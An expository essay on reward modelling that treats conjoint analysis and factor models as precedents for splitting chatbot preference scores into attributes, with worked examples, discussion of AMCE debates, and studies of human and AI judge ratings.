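# Conjoint analysis and factor models as precedents for decomposing human preferences

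## What it means to decompose a preference

Market researchers use conjoint analysis, a survey method, to estimate how much each feature of a product adds to people's liking for the whole. Respondents judge complete products, such as credit cards with different annual fees and cash rebates, and the analyst uses those judgements to estimate the value of each fee and rebate to them. Factor models, which grew out of mental testing in psychology, also explain many judgements by a few underlying properties. The conjoint analyst lists the properties before the survey, whereas a factor model extracts them from patterns in the responses.

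Companies that build AI chatbots collect similar data. They show people two answers to the same request, record which one each person prefers, and use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores an answer by how much people would like it. They then train the chatbot further to produce answers that score well. A single score doesn't show why people liked an answer, so researchers who want to know whether it was for accuracy or friendliness have to split the score into parts. They can name the parts first or learn them from the choices. Researchers in marketing and psychology faced the same decision decades earlier, and their work provides a good deal of evidence about how each option goes wrong.

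### One comparison between two answers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Answer A is 200 words long, brisk, and cites a food-safety agency. Answer B is 100 words long, warm, and cites no source. A rater (a person whose comparisons or scores go into the data) picks A. We can't tell why from her choice alone. She may care about the source, prefer long answers, or dislike a warm tone.

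To decompose the preference is to write the value that rater $u$ places on answer $y$ as a weighted sum:

$$r_u(y) = \sum_k w_{uk}\, b_k(y)$$

Here $b_k(y)$ is the amount of dimension $k$ in the answer, and $w_{uk}$ is the weight this rater gives that dimension. The table applies the formula to the rice question, using invented weights for two raters, Ana and Ben.

| | Cites a source (1 or 0) | Length (hundreds of words) | Warmth of tone (0 to 1) |
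|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Answer B | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Ana's weights | 1.5 | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| Ben's weights | 0.5 | −0.4 | 2.0 |

For Ana, answer A is worth 1.5 − 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.9 and answer B is worth −0.4 + 0.8 = 0.4, so she leans towards A. Ben values A at 0.1 and B at 1.2. They dislike length equally, but Ben enjoys warmth twice as much as Ana does and cares less about the source.

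The sum isn't limited to straight-line effects, because $b_k$ can be any function of the answer. *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis* (Green, Krieger and Wind, 2001) describes three forms that conjoint analysts use. In the first, value rises or falls in a straight line with the amount of an attribute, as it does with length in the table. In the second, each person has an ideal amount, and value drops with the squared distance from it. This would suit a rater who wants about 150 words and dislikes answers that are longer or shorter. In the third, which most analysts prefer, each level of the attribute (short, medium, long) gets a separate value, called a part-worth, and the values don't have to follow a curve.

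Interactions between attributes are harder to include. Ana might welcome a citation in a long answer but find it fussy in a single line, so no fixed value for "cites a source" describes her preference. An analyst can add a term for the combination, but must then estimate another weight. Bryan Orme, vice president of the conjoint software firm Sawtooth Software, lists simple additivity among the method's "heroic assumptions" in a short history of the field, but defends it by arguing that conjoint analysis tends to work well in practice.

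### From values to choices

People do not choose consistently, even between the same two options. A random utility model allows for this by adding noise to each value: the rater compares $r_u(A) + \varepsilon_A$ with $r_u(B) + \varepsilon_B$ and takes the larger. She therefore picks A whenever the difference in noise, $\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A$, is smaller than the difference in value. If each noise term follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, the difference between two independent terms follows the logistic distribution, and the probability of choosing A comes out as

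$$P_u(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_u(A) - r_u(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Equal values give a probability of one half. Ana's difference of 0.5 gives about 62%, and Ben's difference of −1.1 gives about 25%.

Researchers in two fields arrived at this formula separately. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. In the early 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden worked out the version for any number of options, in which the probability of choosing an option is $e^{r}$ for that option divided by the sum of $e^{r}$ over all the options. With two options, dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{r(A)}$ turns McFadden's logit model into Bradley and Terry's. Conjoint analysts fit the logit when they ask respondents to choose between products, and developers of reward models fit Bradley-Terry, so both groups use the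 same equation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states this equivalence explicitly and classes the standard reward model as a binary logit.

The training follows from the formula. For every recorded comparison, the developer takes the score of the preferred answer $y_w$ and the score of the rejected answer $y_l$, and adjusts the model to reduce the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big)$$

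which is large when the rejected answer scores higher. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, puts it, this amounts to logistic regression on reward differences. If $r$ is a weighted sum, it is logistic regression in the most ordinary sense: the predictors are the differences between the two answers in citation, length and warmth, and the coefficients are the weights.

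Because only differences between scores affect the predictions, the scores have no natural zero. Adding ten points to every answer to the rice question would change no prediction. The scores also have no natural unit, since doubling all of Ana's weights has the same effect on her choices as halving the noise. Large estimated weights can therefore mean either strong feelings or little noise. Ratios between weights don't depend on the unit. A source raises Ana's score for an answer by 1.5 and each extra hundred words lowers it by 0.4, so she would accept up to 375 extra words to get a source.

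The two fields differ in what they put inside $r$. A conjoint analyst writes it as an explicit sum of weighted attributes. A reward model is usually a large neural network that takes in the full text of the answer, and its output doesn't separate the effect of length from that of warmth. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) nonetheless interprets the score in conjoint terms, as a compression of many dimensions of quality that should ideally approximate the sum of each dimension times its true weight. It adds that this compression can mislead. If most of the better answers in the data happen to be polite, the model may reward politeness even where it is irrelevant.

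The standard model also makes assumptions that a decomposition does not automatically remove. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several, including that preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), that one number per answer determines them, and that it makes no difference who did the rating. Splitting Ana's value into three terms leaves the first two assumptions in place, because her terms still add up to one number. The third comes from dropping the subscript $u$, as a standard reward model does when it fits a single $r$ to everybody. If equal numbers of Anas and Bens rated the rice answers, A would win about 44% of the time, and the model would show a mild preference for B, even though Ana prefers A and Ben's preference for B is more than mild.

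### Named and learned bases

The formula contains dimensions $b_k$ and weights $w_{uk}$. In a named basis, such as the table above, the analyst defines the dimensions and measures them on every answer before estimating anything, then uses the choices only to estimate the weights. A word count measures length, and a citation is easy to detect, but somebody has to judge warmth, so the measurement can introduce errors of its own.

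Factor models use a learned basis, in which both sets of numbers are unknown. The analyst chooses the number of dimensions, perhaps three, and a fitting procedure searches for three numbers per answer and three per rater whose products best reproduce the recorded choices. The analyst doesn't label the answers for features such as sources or tone. If chatbots that cite sources also tend to write at length, the procedure may well return one dimension on which long, sourced answers score high, which the analyst might then name "thoroughness".

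An ordinary reward model already has a learned basis of a sort. Its last step typically multiplies each internal feature by a weight and adds up the results, which is the formula above with thousands of dimensions and one set of weights for all raters. The features come out of training without labels. Some methods for decomposing preferences replace these features with properties that people can recognise, others keep learned features but let the weights differ from person to person, and some combine recognisable properties with individual weights.

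Conjoint analysis began from the premise, stated by Orme, that people cannot reliably report how they weigh separate features, but that an analyst can infer the weights from their judgements of whole products. Orme calls this a "back-door" approach. On that premise, a developer could not avoid estimating the weights by asking people for them. Marketers have asked anyway. Green and colleagues describe techniques in which respondents rate each level and each attribute directly, and hybrids that combine such ratings with judgements of complete products.

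### How marketing came to name its attributes

Both kinds of basis have precedents in the work of the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone. In the 1920s he proposed that each item in a comparison evokes a value that varies from moment to moment around an average, and he showed how to place items on a scale using the proportion of people who chose one over another. This is a random utility model with normally distributed noise, a single scale and no attributes. In the 1930s he developed multiple factor analysis, which accounts for the correlations among many mental tests by a few unobserved abilities. Each test depends on these abilities in different proportions. This is a learned basis, though he developed it for test scores rather than choices.

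In 1964 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey asked the more basic question of when a judgement can be written as a sum. Their theory of conjoint measurement uses only a person's ranking of combinations, such as answers at several levels of length and warmth. One condition on the ranking is that if Ana prefers the warmer of two short answers, she also prefers the warmer of two long ones. Another condition involves three levels of each attribute, with levels of warmth $a, b, c$ and levels of length $x, y, z$. If she ranks $(a,y)$ above $(b,x)$ and $(b,z)$ above $(c,y)$, then she must rank $(a,z)$ above $(c,x)$. A sum requires this because adding the first two inequalities and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides gives the third. If these conditions hold, along with two technical ones about how finely the levels divide, the ranking alone is enough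 to construct numerical scales for warmth and length whose sum reproduces it.

The theory made no allowance for the mistakes in real rankings, and some psychologists give this as a reason their field used it so little. Marketing researchers found a use for the theory after learned dimensions disappointed them. In the late 1960s Paul Green of the Wharton School was among the first in marketing to apply multidimensional scaling, which uses people's judgements of how alike brands are to place the brands on a map, with similar ones close together. The axes come out of the data, and the analyst has to interpret them.

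The maps were attractive, but early users were often dismayed to learn that they were better at diagnosis than at prediction. Green and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of translating between the map and the product. A company that wants to launch a product has to turn a position on a perceived dimension into things it can change, and it has to know where a given change would move the product on the map. Neither translation is one to one. For example, an analyst might read one axis on a map of soft drinks as "sophistication". The manufacturer can change the sugar, the bottle and the price, but it can't adjust sophistication directly, and several quite different recipes might end up at the same point on the map.

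Conjoint analysis removed the need to translate results into product changes by starting from attributes that the company controlled. Green and Vithala Rao circulated a working paper in 1969 and in 1971 published the first article on the method in a marketing journal. A bank that knows how much customers value annual fees of 20 and 50 dollars can directly estimate how cutting the fee from 50 to 20 dollars would affect demand. By analogy, a developer can instruct a chatbot to cite its sources or to write less, but can't turn a high weight on the second of three unlabelled dimensions into an instruction without first interpreting that dimension.

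Most of this history comes from people with a stake in conjoint analysis, since Green helped create the method and Orme's firm sells software for it. Green (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled hoping that conjoint analysis would complement the maps rather than replace them, and still listed models that combine the two methods among the problems worth working on. Mapping survived in marketing, largely as an aid to analysis and presentation.

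### Two collections of chatbot ratings

Testing these ideas on reward models requires data on who preferred what, much of which comes from two public datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people born in 75 countries converse with 21 language models and rate the answers on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100. The dataset links the resulting 8,011 conversations to a survey of each participant's background, values and wishes for how an AI should behave.

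In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) released Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In each comparison, a person chose the best of four answers. The paper also reports a separate survey of about 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the same five countries, who chose among answers that mostly represented opposing values.

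PRISM and Community Alignment suit different kinds of decomposition. PRISM's slider records how strongly someone prefers an answer, although Kirk and colleagues concede that scores are noisier than choices and harder to compare between people. They also told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer so that length would not distort the ratings, which leaves little variation from which to estimate a weight on length. Community Alignment does not record strength of preference, but the median person made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM. For 2,582 of its prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, whereas every PRISM participant wrote the prompts for their own conversations. A factor model needs that overlap if its only data about an answer is who liked it. All the answers in Community Alignment come from one model, as *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out, though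 that model was prompted for a range of stances.

PRISM also provides evidence on whether people can report their own weights. Before their conversations, participants rated how important it was that an AI be factual, fluent, creative and so on. Nearly everyone rated factuality, fluency and helpfulness highly, with averages between 86 and 89 out of 100. Reflecting the person's own values averaged 54, and its ratings varied widely. After each conversation, participants rated the same attributes as reasons for having preferred one model's answer. The two sets of ratings correlated only weakly. Kirk and colleagues caution that the topic of conversation, the models on offer or the design of the task may explain the weak correlation. The later ratings are also self-reports, so the result is consistent with the conjoint analysts' premise but doesn't prove it.

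## Designing and estimating a conjoint study

If people cannot reliably report how much weight they give each attribute, an analyst has to infer the weights, and what she can infer depends on the options she shows them. She therefore makes many of the decisions that limit a conjoint study before any respondent answers a question.

### Choosing attributes and levels

Analysts usually compile the list of attributes from focus groups, customer interviews and the knowledge of company staff. In the credit-card study that Green and colleagues describe, researchers settled on 12 attributes, including the annual price, the cash rebate, baggage insurance and a discount on airport limousines. Price had six levels, from 0 to 100 dollars, and five of the other attributes had two levels each. The 12 attributes had 35 levels in total.

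An attribute belongs on the list if it influences at least some customers and the company can change it. It should also be distinct from the others. A chatbot developer who listed both "warm" and "friendly" would have to write answers that were warm but unfriendly, and raters would struggle to make sense of them.

The opposite mistake is to change several properties together and treat them as one attribute. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), whose *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* did much to bring the method into political science, discuss an experiment on attitudes to immigration. The experimenters made the immigrant in a news story either Russian or Mexican by changing his face, name and country of origin. Readers may associate any of these with a certain education, language or religion, so nobody can tell which of them produced the difference in reactions. Statisticians call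 such effects aliased, meaning that they always occur together in the data.

One solution is to vary a single attribute. In an earlier survey, Hainmueller and a co-author asked some people whether the United States should admit more low-skilled immigrants and others whether it should admit more high-skilled immigrants. Only the words "low" and "high" differed between the two versions, so any difference in the answers must come from those words. But each further attribute needs its own experiment, and people who hear only about skill may give it more weight than they would if they also knew an immigrant's country and job. A conjoint study varies many attributes independently, so the analyst can compare their effects on one scale.

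The levels also need care, because respondents can interpret a level like "long" differently, while "200 words" means the same to all of them. In an experiment on presidential candidates, Hainmueller and colleagues listed "White" and "Caucasian" as separate levels of ethnic background to find out whether respondents reacted differently to the two terms.

The number of attributes is a compromise between leaving something out and overloading the respondent. Green and colleagues report that with six or seven attributes at two or three levels, one person can judge the complete set of 16 to 32 cards, each describing a whole product. In a larger study, the analyst can either give each person a few of the cards or use partial profiles, which mention two or three attributes at a time. Partial profiles are easier to read, but respondents may guess at the attributes they can't see. In adaptive conjoint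 analysis, developed by Sawtooth Software, a computer picks the next pair of partial profiles based on the respondent's earlier answers.

### Building the profiles

The 12 credit-card attributes allow 186,624 different cards. The researchers used 64 of them, less than 0.04%, and asked each respondent to consider eight. They picked the 64 with a fractional factorial design, which uses only a small selection of the possible combinations. Theirs was an orthogonal array, which balances the selection so that the levels of one attribute are uncorrelated with the levels of every other. This lets the analyst estimate the effect of the annual price separately from the effect of the rebate.

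The saving depends on assuming in advance that most interactions between attributes are negligible. If the value of a card is the sum of its part-worths, the analyst has to estimate only 24 numbers, a constant and 23 differences between levels, and 64 cards are enough for that. Allowing every pair of attributes to interact would add another 235 numbers, too many to estimate from 64 cards.

Political scientists more often let a computer draw the level of each attribute at random. In the candidate experiment, Hainmueller and colleagues used six attributes with six levels each and two with two levels each, which makes 186,624 possible combinations. Each respondent saw six random pairs, so most of the possible candidates may never have been shown. That does little harm to the averages, since each level appears alongside many different combinations of the other attributes. Random drawing also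 keeps every combination possible, so an analyst with enough respondents can look for an interaction she hadn't thought of beforehand. A fixed design balances the levels exactly rather than only on average, and it needs fewer answers for the same precision if the interactions really are small.

Random draws can also produce implausible profiles. In an experiment on which immigrants to admit, the same researchers allowed escaping persecution as a reason for applying only when the applicant came from a country where this was plausible, such as Iraq or Sudan. They also gave doctors and research scientists at least two years of college. Such restrictions keep the profiles believable, but they reintroduce some correlation between attributes. To estimate the effect of being a doctor, the analyst has to compare doctors with other applicants who went to college.

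The researcher must also decide how many people to survey. The usual calculation starts from the smallest effect she wants to detect, which is hard to choose when a study has dozens of effects of unknown size. Checking the results every day and stopping once they look significant is worse, because it greatly raises the chance of a false positive. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, adapt a type of confidence interval that remains valid however often the analyst checks the results. Across common conjoint designs, their method frequently gave a better than even chance of stopping early, and it often reduced the number of respondents by more than 25% on average.

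### Collecting ratings or choices

The first computer program for conjoint analysis, Monanova, took rankings as input, in keeping with the theory of Luce and Tukey. Its users soon learned they could ask respondents for ratings instead and analyse them with ordinary regression. In the credit-card study, respondents first sorted the cards by preference and then rated how likely they were to take out each one, from 0 to 100.

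A rating, like PRISM's slider, shows how strongly someone prefers an option but is hard to compare between people. Choice-based studies became the most common kind of conjoint analysis partly because shoppers and voters also choose between options in real life rather than rate them. But a respondent who dislikes both options must still choose one, which hides the dislike, so Hainmueller and colleagues asked respondents both to choose a profile and to rate each one from one to seven.

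Either format may reduce the pressure to give a socially acceptable answer. Each profile lists several attributes, so a respondent who doesn't want to vote for a woman can tell herself that she objected to the candidate's age or profession.

### Estimating the part-worths

Suppose an analyst wants to know how a third rater, Clara, values sources, length and warmth in answers to the rice question. Each attribute has two levels, coded +1 and −1: a source or none, 200 words or 100, a warm tone or a neutral one. The levels combine into eight possible answers. The analyst shows Clara four, and she rates each out of ten.

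| Source | Length | Warmth | Clara's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | 8 |
| + | − | − | 5 |
| − | + | − | 4 |
| − | − | + | 3 |

The average rating is 5. To find the effect of a source, the analyst adds the ratings of the answers that have one, subtracts the ratings of those that don't, and divides by four: (8 + 5 − 4 − 3) / 4 = 1.5. The same sum with the signs from the other columns gives 1.0 for length and 0.5 for warmth. So

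$$\text{rating} = 5 + 1.5\,S + 1.0\,L + 0.5\,W$$

where $S$, $L$ and $W$ are the codes in the table. The part-worth of having a source is +1.5 and that of having none is −1.5, which means that adding a source raises Clara's rating by three points. Analysts often shift the numbers so that the worst level of each attribute is worth zero, in which case the source is worth 3, the extra hundred words 2 and the warm tone 1.

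Least-squares regression gives the same result and also handles unbalanced designs. If Clara had chosen between pairs of answers, the analyst would have used logistic regression instead.

The equation reproduces all four ratings exactly, but this is not evidence for it, because its four numbers (an average and three effects) can be chosen to fit any four ratings. The data also have another explanation. In each row, the product of the signs for source and length equals the sign for warmth (+, −, −, +). Clara may therefore be indifferent to warmth and instead give half a point more when source and length match (a long answer with a source, or a short one without) and half a point less when they don't. This design cannot separate the effect of warmth from the interaction between source and length.

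The two explanations differ only in what they predict for the four answers that Clara didn't see:

| Unseen answer | Rating if warmth adds 0.5 | Rating if source and length interact |
|---|---|---|
| Source, 200 words, neutral | 7 | 8 |
| Source, 100 words, warm | 6 | 5 |
| No source, 200 words, warm | 5 | 4 |
| No source, 100 words, neutral | 2 | 3 |

Mixtures of the two would fit as well, because the analyst has estimated only the sum of the warmth effect and the interaction. A warmth effect of 1.5 with an interaction of −1.0, for example, has the same sum. Her estimate for source likewise includes any interaction between length and warmth, and her estimate for length includes any between source and warmth. If the interaction was the true cause and she tells the developer to make the chatbot warmer, Clara's ratings won't improve.

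Showing Clara the other four answers would settle the matter but double the length of the survey. This is feasible with three attributes but impossible with 12. In the credit-card study, each respondent gave only eight ratings, too few to estimate even the additive model's 24 parameters, so the researchers also asked direct questions about the levels and attributes. Other methods estimate each respondent's weights using information from the rest of the sample.

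### Computing importance

Clients often ask which attribute matters most. Analysts usually answer with an importance score, which is the gap between an attribute's best and worst part-worths divided by the sum of those gaps across all attributes. Clara's gaps are 3 for source, 2 for length and 1 for warmth, so their importance scores are 50%, 33% and 17%.

These percentages depend on the levels that the analyst chose. Suppose Clara's liking rises by two points for every hundred words of length. If the analyst had compared 100 words with 400, the gap for length would have been 6. Its importance would have risen to 60%, while the source fell to 30% and warmth to 10%, even though Clara's tastes were the same. In the credit-card study, the importance of the annual price reflects a comparison between a free card and one that costs 100 dollars. If the most expensive card had cost 20 dollars, price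 would have looked much less important.

Importance also tends to rise with the number of levels an attribute has, even if its range stays the same. Green and colleagues list work on this problem from as early as 1982. Random error also distorts importance, because the gap between an attribute's best and worst levels can't be negative. An attribute that Clara ignores will still get a positive score if her ratings are at all erratic.

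A trade-off is safer to report. Clara values a source at three points and a hundred extra words at two, so a source is worth as much to her as 150 extra words. If value rises linearly with length, this figure stays the same whichever lengths the analyst tests.

### Testing additivity

All of these calculations assume that part-worths add, so that a source raises Clara's rating by the same amount in a long answer as in a short one. When every attribute has two levels, the analyst can check this by showing every combination and estimating the interactions. With three levels, the analyst can also check whether the rankings satisfy a condition that Luce and Tukey set out, now called double cancellation. Suppose another rater, Dev, ranks nine answers from 1 (worst) to 9 (best).

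| | 100 words | 200 words | 300 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Neutral | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Warm | 6 | 7 | 9 |

No set of part-worths for length and warmth can reproduce Dev's ranking, even though he prefers a warmer answer at any length and a longer one at any warmth. He puts the cold 200-word answer above the neutral 100-word answer. If his values add, going from 100 to 200 words must be worth more to him than going from cold to neutral. He also puts the neutral 300-word answer above the warm 200-word answer, so going from 200 to 300 words must be worth more than going from neutral to warm. Going from 100 to 300 words must then be worth more than going from cold to warm. Dev should therefore prefer the cold 300-word answer to the warm 100-word answer, but he ranks them the other way round.

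But Dev may have made a mistake, and because the theory doesn't allow for error, it gives no threshold for how many contradictions are too many. In practice, an analyst is more likely to add an interaction to the model and check whether the model then predicts new answers better. If the design has aliased that interaction with another effect, she needs to collect new data first.

### The average marginal component effect

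Hainmueller and colleagues proposed a measure that does not assume additivity. They pointed out that marketing researchers and economists usually begin with a theory of how people decide, so their estimates are valid only if the theory is true. Respondents might add up values, but they might also judge by the most important attribute alone, or take the first option that seems good enough.

Their measure, the average marginal component effect (AMCE), is the average change in the probability that people choose an option when one of its attributes changes from a baseline level to another level. The average runs over respondents, over the other attributes of the option and over the options it competes with. In symbols, the AMCE of level $\ell$ of attribute $j$, relative to the baseline $\ell_0$, is

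$$\tau_{j\ell} = E\big[\bar Y(\ell, A_{-j}) - \bar Y(\ell_0, A_{-j})\big]$$

Here $A_{-j}$ stands for the option's other attributes, drawn at random, and $\bar Y$ is the proportion of people who would choose the option against a random competitor. When the computer draws all levels independently, the analyst can estimate the AMCE by subtracting one proportion from another. If respondents choose 56% of the answers with a source and 44% of those without, the estimated AMCE of a source is 12 percentage points. A regression of the choices on the levels gives the same estimate, and Molitor and colleagues explain that this holds even when people's preferences aren't additive. The analyst still has to assume that earlier tasks don't influence later ones and that the order of the options doesn't affect the choice.

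In a recent application, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 14,239 people each judged nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, or 256,302 proposals in total. Its main results are marginal means, which are the percentages before the subtraction (the 56% and the 44% in the example). Marginal means are useful for comparing groups of people because an AMCE is relative to a baseline. Two groups that agree about a level can still have different AMCEs for it if they disagree about the baseline.

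The AMCE doesn't require a theory of choice, but it depends on the mix of options in the study as well as the people who judged them. Suppose that for Ana, raising an answer's warmth from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 0.6 to its value. If the two answers are otherwise equally good, the change raises her probability of choosing the warmer one from 50% to 65%. If the warmer answer is three points worse in other respects, the probability rises only from 5% to 8%. Ana's weight on warmth is the same in both cases, but a study full of lopsided comparisons will give a smaller AMCE for warmth than a study of close ones.

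Imai (2020), in *Conjoint Controversy*, warns against giving every level the same probability without a good reason. The candidate experiment had six income levels, the highest being $5.1 million a year. Drawing them with equal probability makes one candidate in six that rich, and an effect averaged over this mix of candidates may not apply to a typical election.

### The dispute over majority preferences

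A positive AMCE doesn't necessarily mean that most voters favour the attribute, though political scientists often read it that way. In *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) proved that the AMCE can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference, even when every respondent is perfectly consistent. Imai reproduces one of their examples, which has five voters and four candidates.

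| Rank | Three voters | Two voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male Republican | Female Democrat |
| 2 | Female Republican | Female Republican |
| 3 | Male Democrat | Male Democrat |
| 4 | Female Democrat | Male Republican |

Within each party, three of the five voters prefer the man. If every candidate runs against each of the others, each has three contests with five voters, so the two men together have 30 chances to win a vote, as do the two women. The men win 14 votes and the women 16, so the AMCE of being male is 14/30 − 16/30, or about −7 percentage points.

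The voters who prefer men care more about party than gender, so they use gender only to rank candidates of the same party. The two who prefer women rank both women above both men. Their stronger preference outweighs the larger number of voters who prefer men.

Kirk Bansak replied with Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto. They accept the arithmetic but defend the AMCE as an attribute's average effect on a candidate's share of the vote, which is what most research on elections tries to measure. In the example, a party that replaced a man with a woman would gain about seven points on average against a random opponent. They also think intensity should count, because real candidates differ in many ways at once and a mild preference rarely decides between them. The same argument can be applied to chatbots. Nearly every rater may prefer an answer without a stray double space, but hardly anyone would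 accept a worse answer to avoid one. Counting the raters who prefer tidy spacing would make it one of the most popular attributes, but its AMCE would be close to zero.

However, the men win three of their four contests against women despite receiving fewer votes overall, because they win each of the three by three votes to two and lose the fourth by five to nothing. Bansak and his co-authors caution against reading the AMCE as a change in the probability of victory.

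Imai concluded that both sides' claims were true and that they disagreed only about which quantity is useful. The alternatives are harder to estimate. Counting the people who prefer an attribute requires a model of each person's preferences, and a typical respondent makes only a few relevant choices. Abramson and colleagues have used machine learning to estimate this count, but Bansak and his co-authors doubt that ordinary conjoint data can support such an estimate. The average is the right measure for a developer who wants to know how much a warmer tone would raise the proportion of comparisons a chatbot wins, but it doesn't show that most users want a warmer chatbot.

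### Predicting choices outside the model

A model that fits the answers used to estimate it may still predict others poorly, so analysts hold back some tasks and check how often the model predicts them correctly. This held-out accuracy should be compared with both chance and the highest accuracy possible. Guessing gets half of two-way choices right and a quarter of four-way choices. The upper limit is usually well below 100% because people are inconsistent. Even an analyst who knew Ana's weights exactly could do no better than 62% on the two rice answers, and if Ana saw that pair twice, she would make the same choice both times only 53% of the time.

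Held-out tasks from the same survey are also an easy test, because they have the same format and attributes as the tasks used for estimation and no consequences for the respondent. Evidence about real decisions is scarcer because it requires a setting in which people choose among options with known attributes.

Some Swiss municipalities used to vote by secret ballot on individual applications for citizenship, after sending voters a leaflet that described each applicant. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto asked survey respondents to judge hypothetical applicants with the same attributes, and compared the results with the referendums. Of the survey designs they tried, the one that showed two applicants side by side matched the referendums most closely. On average, its estimates of the attributes' effects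 were within two percentage points of the effects in the real votes.

This is strong evidence that a hypothetical survey can recover average effects, but the figure doesn't measure how often the researchers could have predicted an individual's vote. The setting was also unusually favourable, because voters received leaflets listing much the same attributes as the survey. Someone comparing two chatbot answers gets no such list and has to notice unprompted that, for example, one cites no source.

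## Using named attributes in a reward model

Conjoint analysis and a reward model with named attributes both end by regressing choices on attributes, but the earlier steps differ. A conjoint analyst writes the options, so she knows which ones cite a source and can make sure that half of them do. Chatbot answers are free text, so someone must first judge how much of each attribute an answer contains. Nobody assigned these attributes at random, and they often occur together, as when longer answers also cite more sources.

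### Scoring free text

For HelpSteer, a dataset Nvidia released in 2023, people scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Paying people to score dozens of attributes is expensive, so many developers now use a language model instead, called an AI judge.

An AI judge's scores depend on the wording of the request. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten models and found that changing only the rating scale could shift the measured bias by up to 0.93 points. When the models classified answers as right or wrong, detailed instructions made them 28.9 percentage points stricter but rarely changed their accuracy.

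Judges also differ in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI judges mark the same 977 Brazilian school essays. The harshest and most lenient judges' average marks differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, although all 12 judges' marks correlated about equally well with human marks. Severity matters less for a reward model if the same judge scores both answers, because only the difference between scores counts. But average marks fell by 133 points between two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, so an answer scored before the upgrade would look better than an identical one scored afterwards.

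### The halo effect

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect, in which people with a good overall impression of somebody tend to score that person highly on every separate quality. People can score answers the same way, and a regression can then make high attribute scores look like a cause of the preference when they are an effect of it.

Suppose Clara doesn't care about warmth. After choosing between two answers, she scores both for warmth and gives the winner an extra half point because she likes it. Across many pairs, the answers she prefers will look half a point warmer than the ones she rejects, and the regression will give warmth a positive weight. Held-out accuracy won't expose the mistake, because the held-out scores have the same bias. Having one person choose and another score helps, but the two may still share an overall impression of the answers that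 biases the scores.

AI judges also show a halo effect. Sunkavalli measured it by fitting a model that accounted for essay quality, judge severity and criterion difficulty, then checking whether the remaining errors in a judge's five sub-scores were correlated. When six of the cheaper judges gave all five scores at once, the median correlation was 0.31. Asking for each score in a separate request reduced it to 0.16. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also uses one criterion per request in its main tests, following research on human raters.

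Human scores don't necessarily show less halo than AI scores. On two sets of American essays, the more halo-prone of two trained human raters showed at least as much halo as any AI judge. But Sunkavalli considers the comparison unresolved because the figures vary greatly with the calibration.

### Attributes that occur together

Attributes that occur together are partly aliased, even if they are scored perfectly. If the difference in length between two answers has a correlation of 0.9 with the difference in detail, the standard error of each weight is about 2.3 times as large as in an orthogonal array, and the developer needs about five times as many comparisons for the same precision.

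Analysts often stabilize such estimates by adding a penalty for large weights. The penalty tends to spread weight across attributes that occur together, so length gets some of the weight even if raters care only about detail. More data reduces these problems but doesn't remove the bias caused by a relevant property that nobody scored.

### The JudgeProfile experiment

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the whole procedure to 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. They asked 21 AI judges which answer in each pair was better and, in separate requests, which one had more of each of 87 attributes. The attributes range from factual accuracy to humour and hedging. They include both warmth and friendliness, an overlap that a conjoint analyst would try to avoid.

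AI judges sometimes favour an answer because of its position, so Cao and colleagues asked every attribute question twice, swapping the order of the answers, and kept the result only if it was the same both times. This took 182.7 million requests. The two smallest models picked whichever answer came second about 80% of the time, and Cao and colleagues left them out of the main analysis of agreement.

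Two judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% for judges who chose the same winner. In one case, the judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, yet all 19 found the second more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent reply found the first more insightful. Cao and colleagues call this agreement "hidden consensus" and distinguish perception (how a judge compares the answers on each attribute) from prioritisation (how much each attribute counts).

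The 85.9% agreement on attributes covers only the comparisons where each judge gave the same answer in both orders, about 22% of the total. When each attribute is judged only once, agreement falls to 69.5%. The judges made their overall choices only once, so inconsistent choices could not be filtered out as inconsistent attribute judgements were. On a matched set of pairs with everything judged once, judges agreed about equally often on attribute comparisons (76.5%) and overall choices (76.7%).

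Agreement was also much lower on some of the attributes that matter most. Among all 21 judges, pairs of judges who chose different winners agreed 64.2% of the time on which answer was more factually accurate and 66.0% of the time on which had the more correct final answer, while guessing would give 50%. They agreed on verbosity 92.5% of the time. Different priorities therefore explain disputes about style better than disputes about correctness, where the judges often disagreed about the answers themselves.

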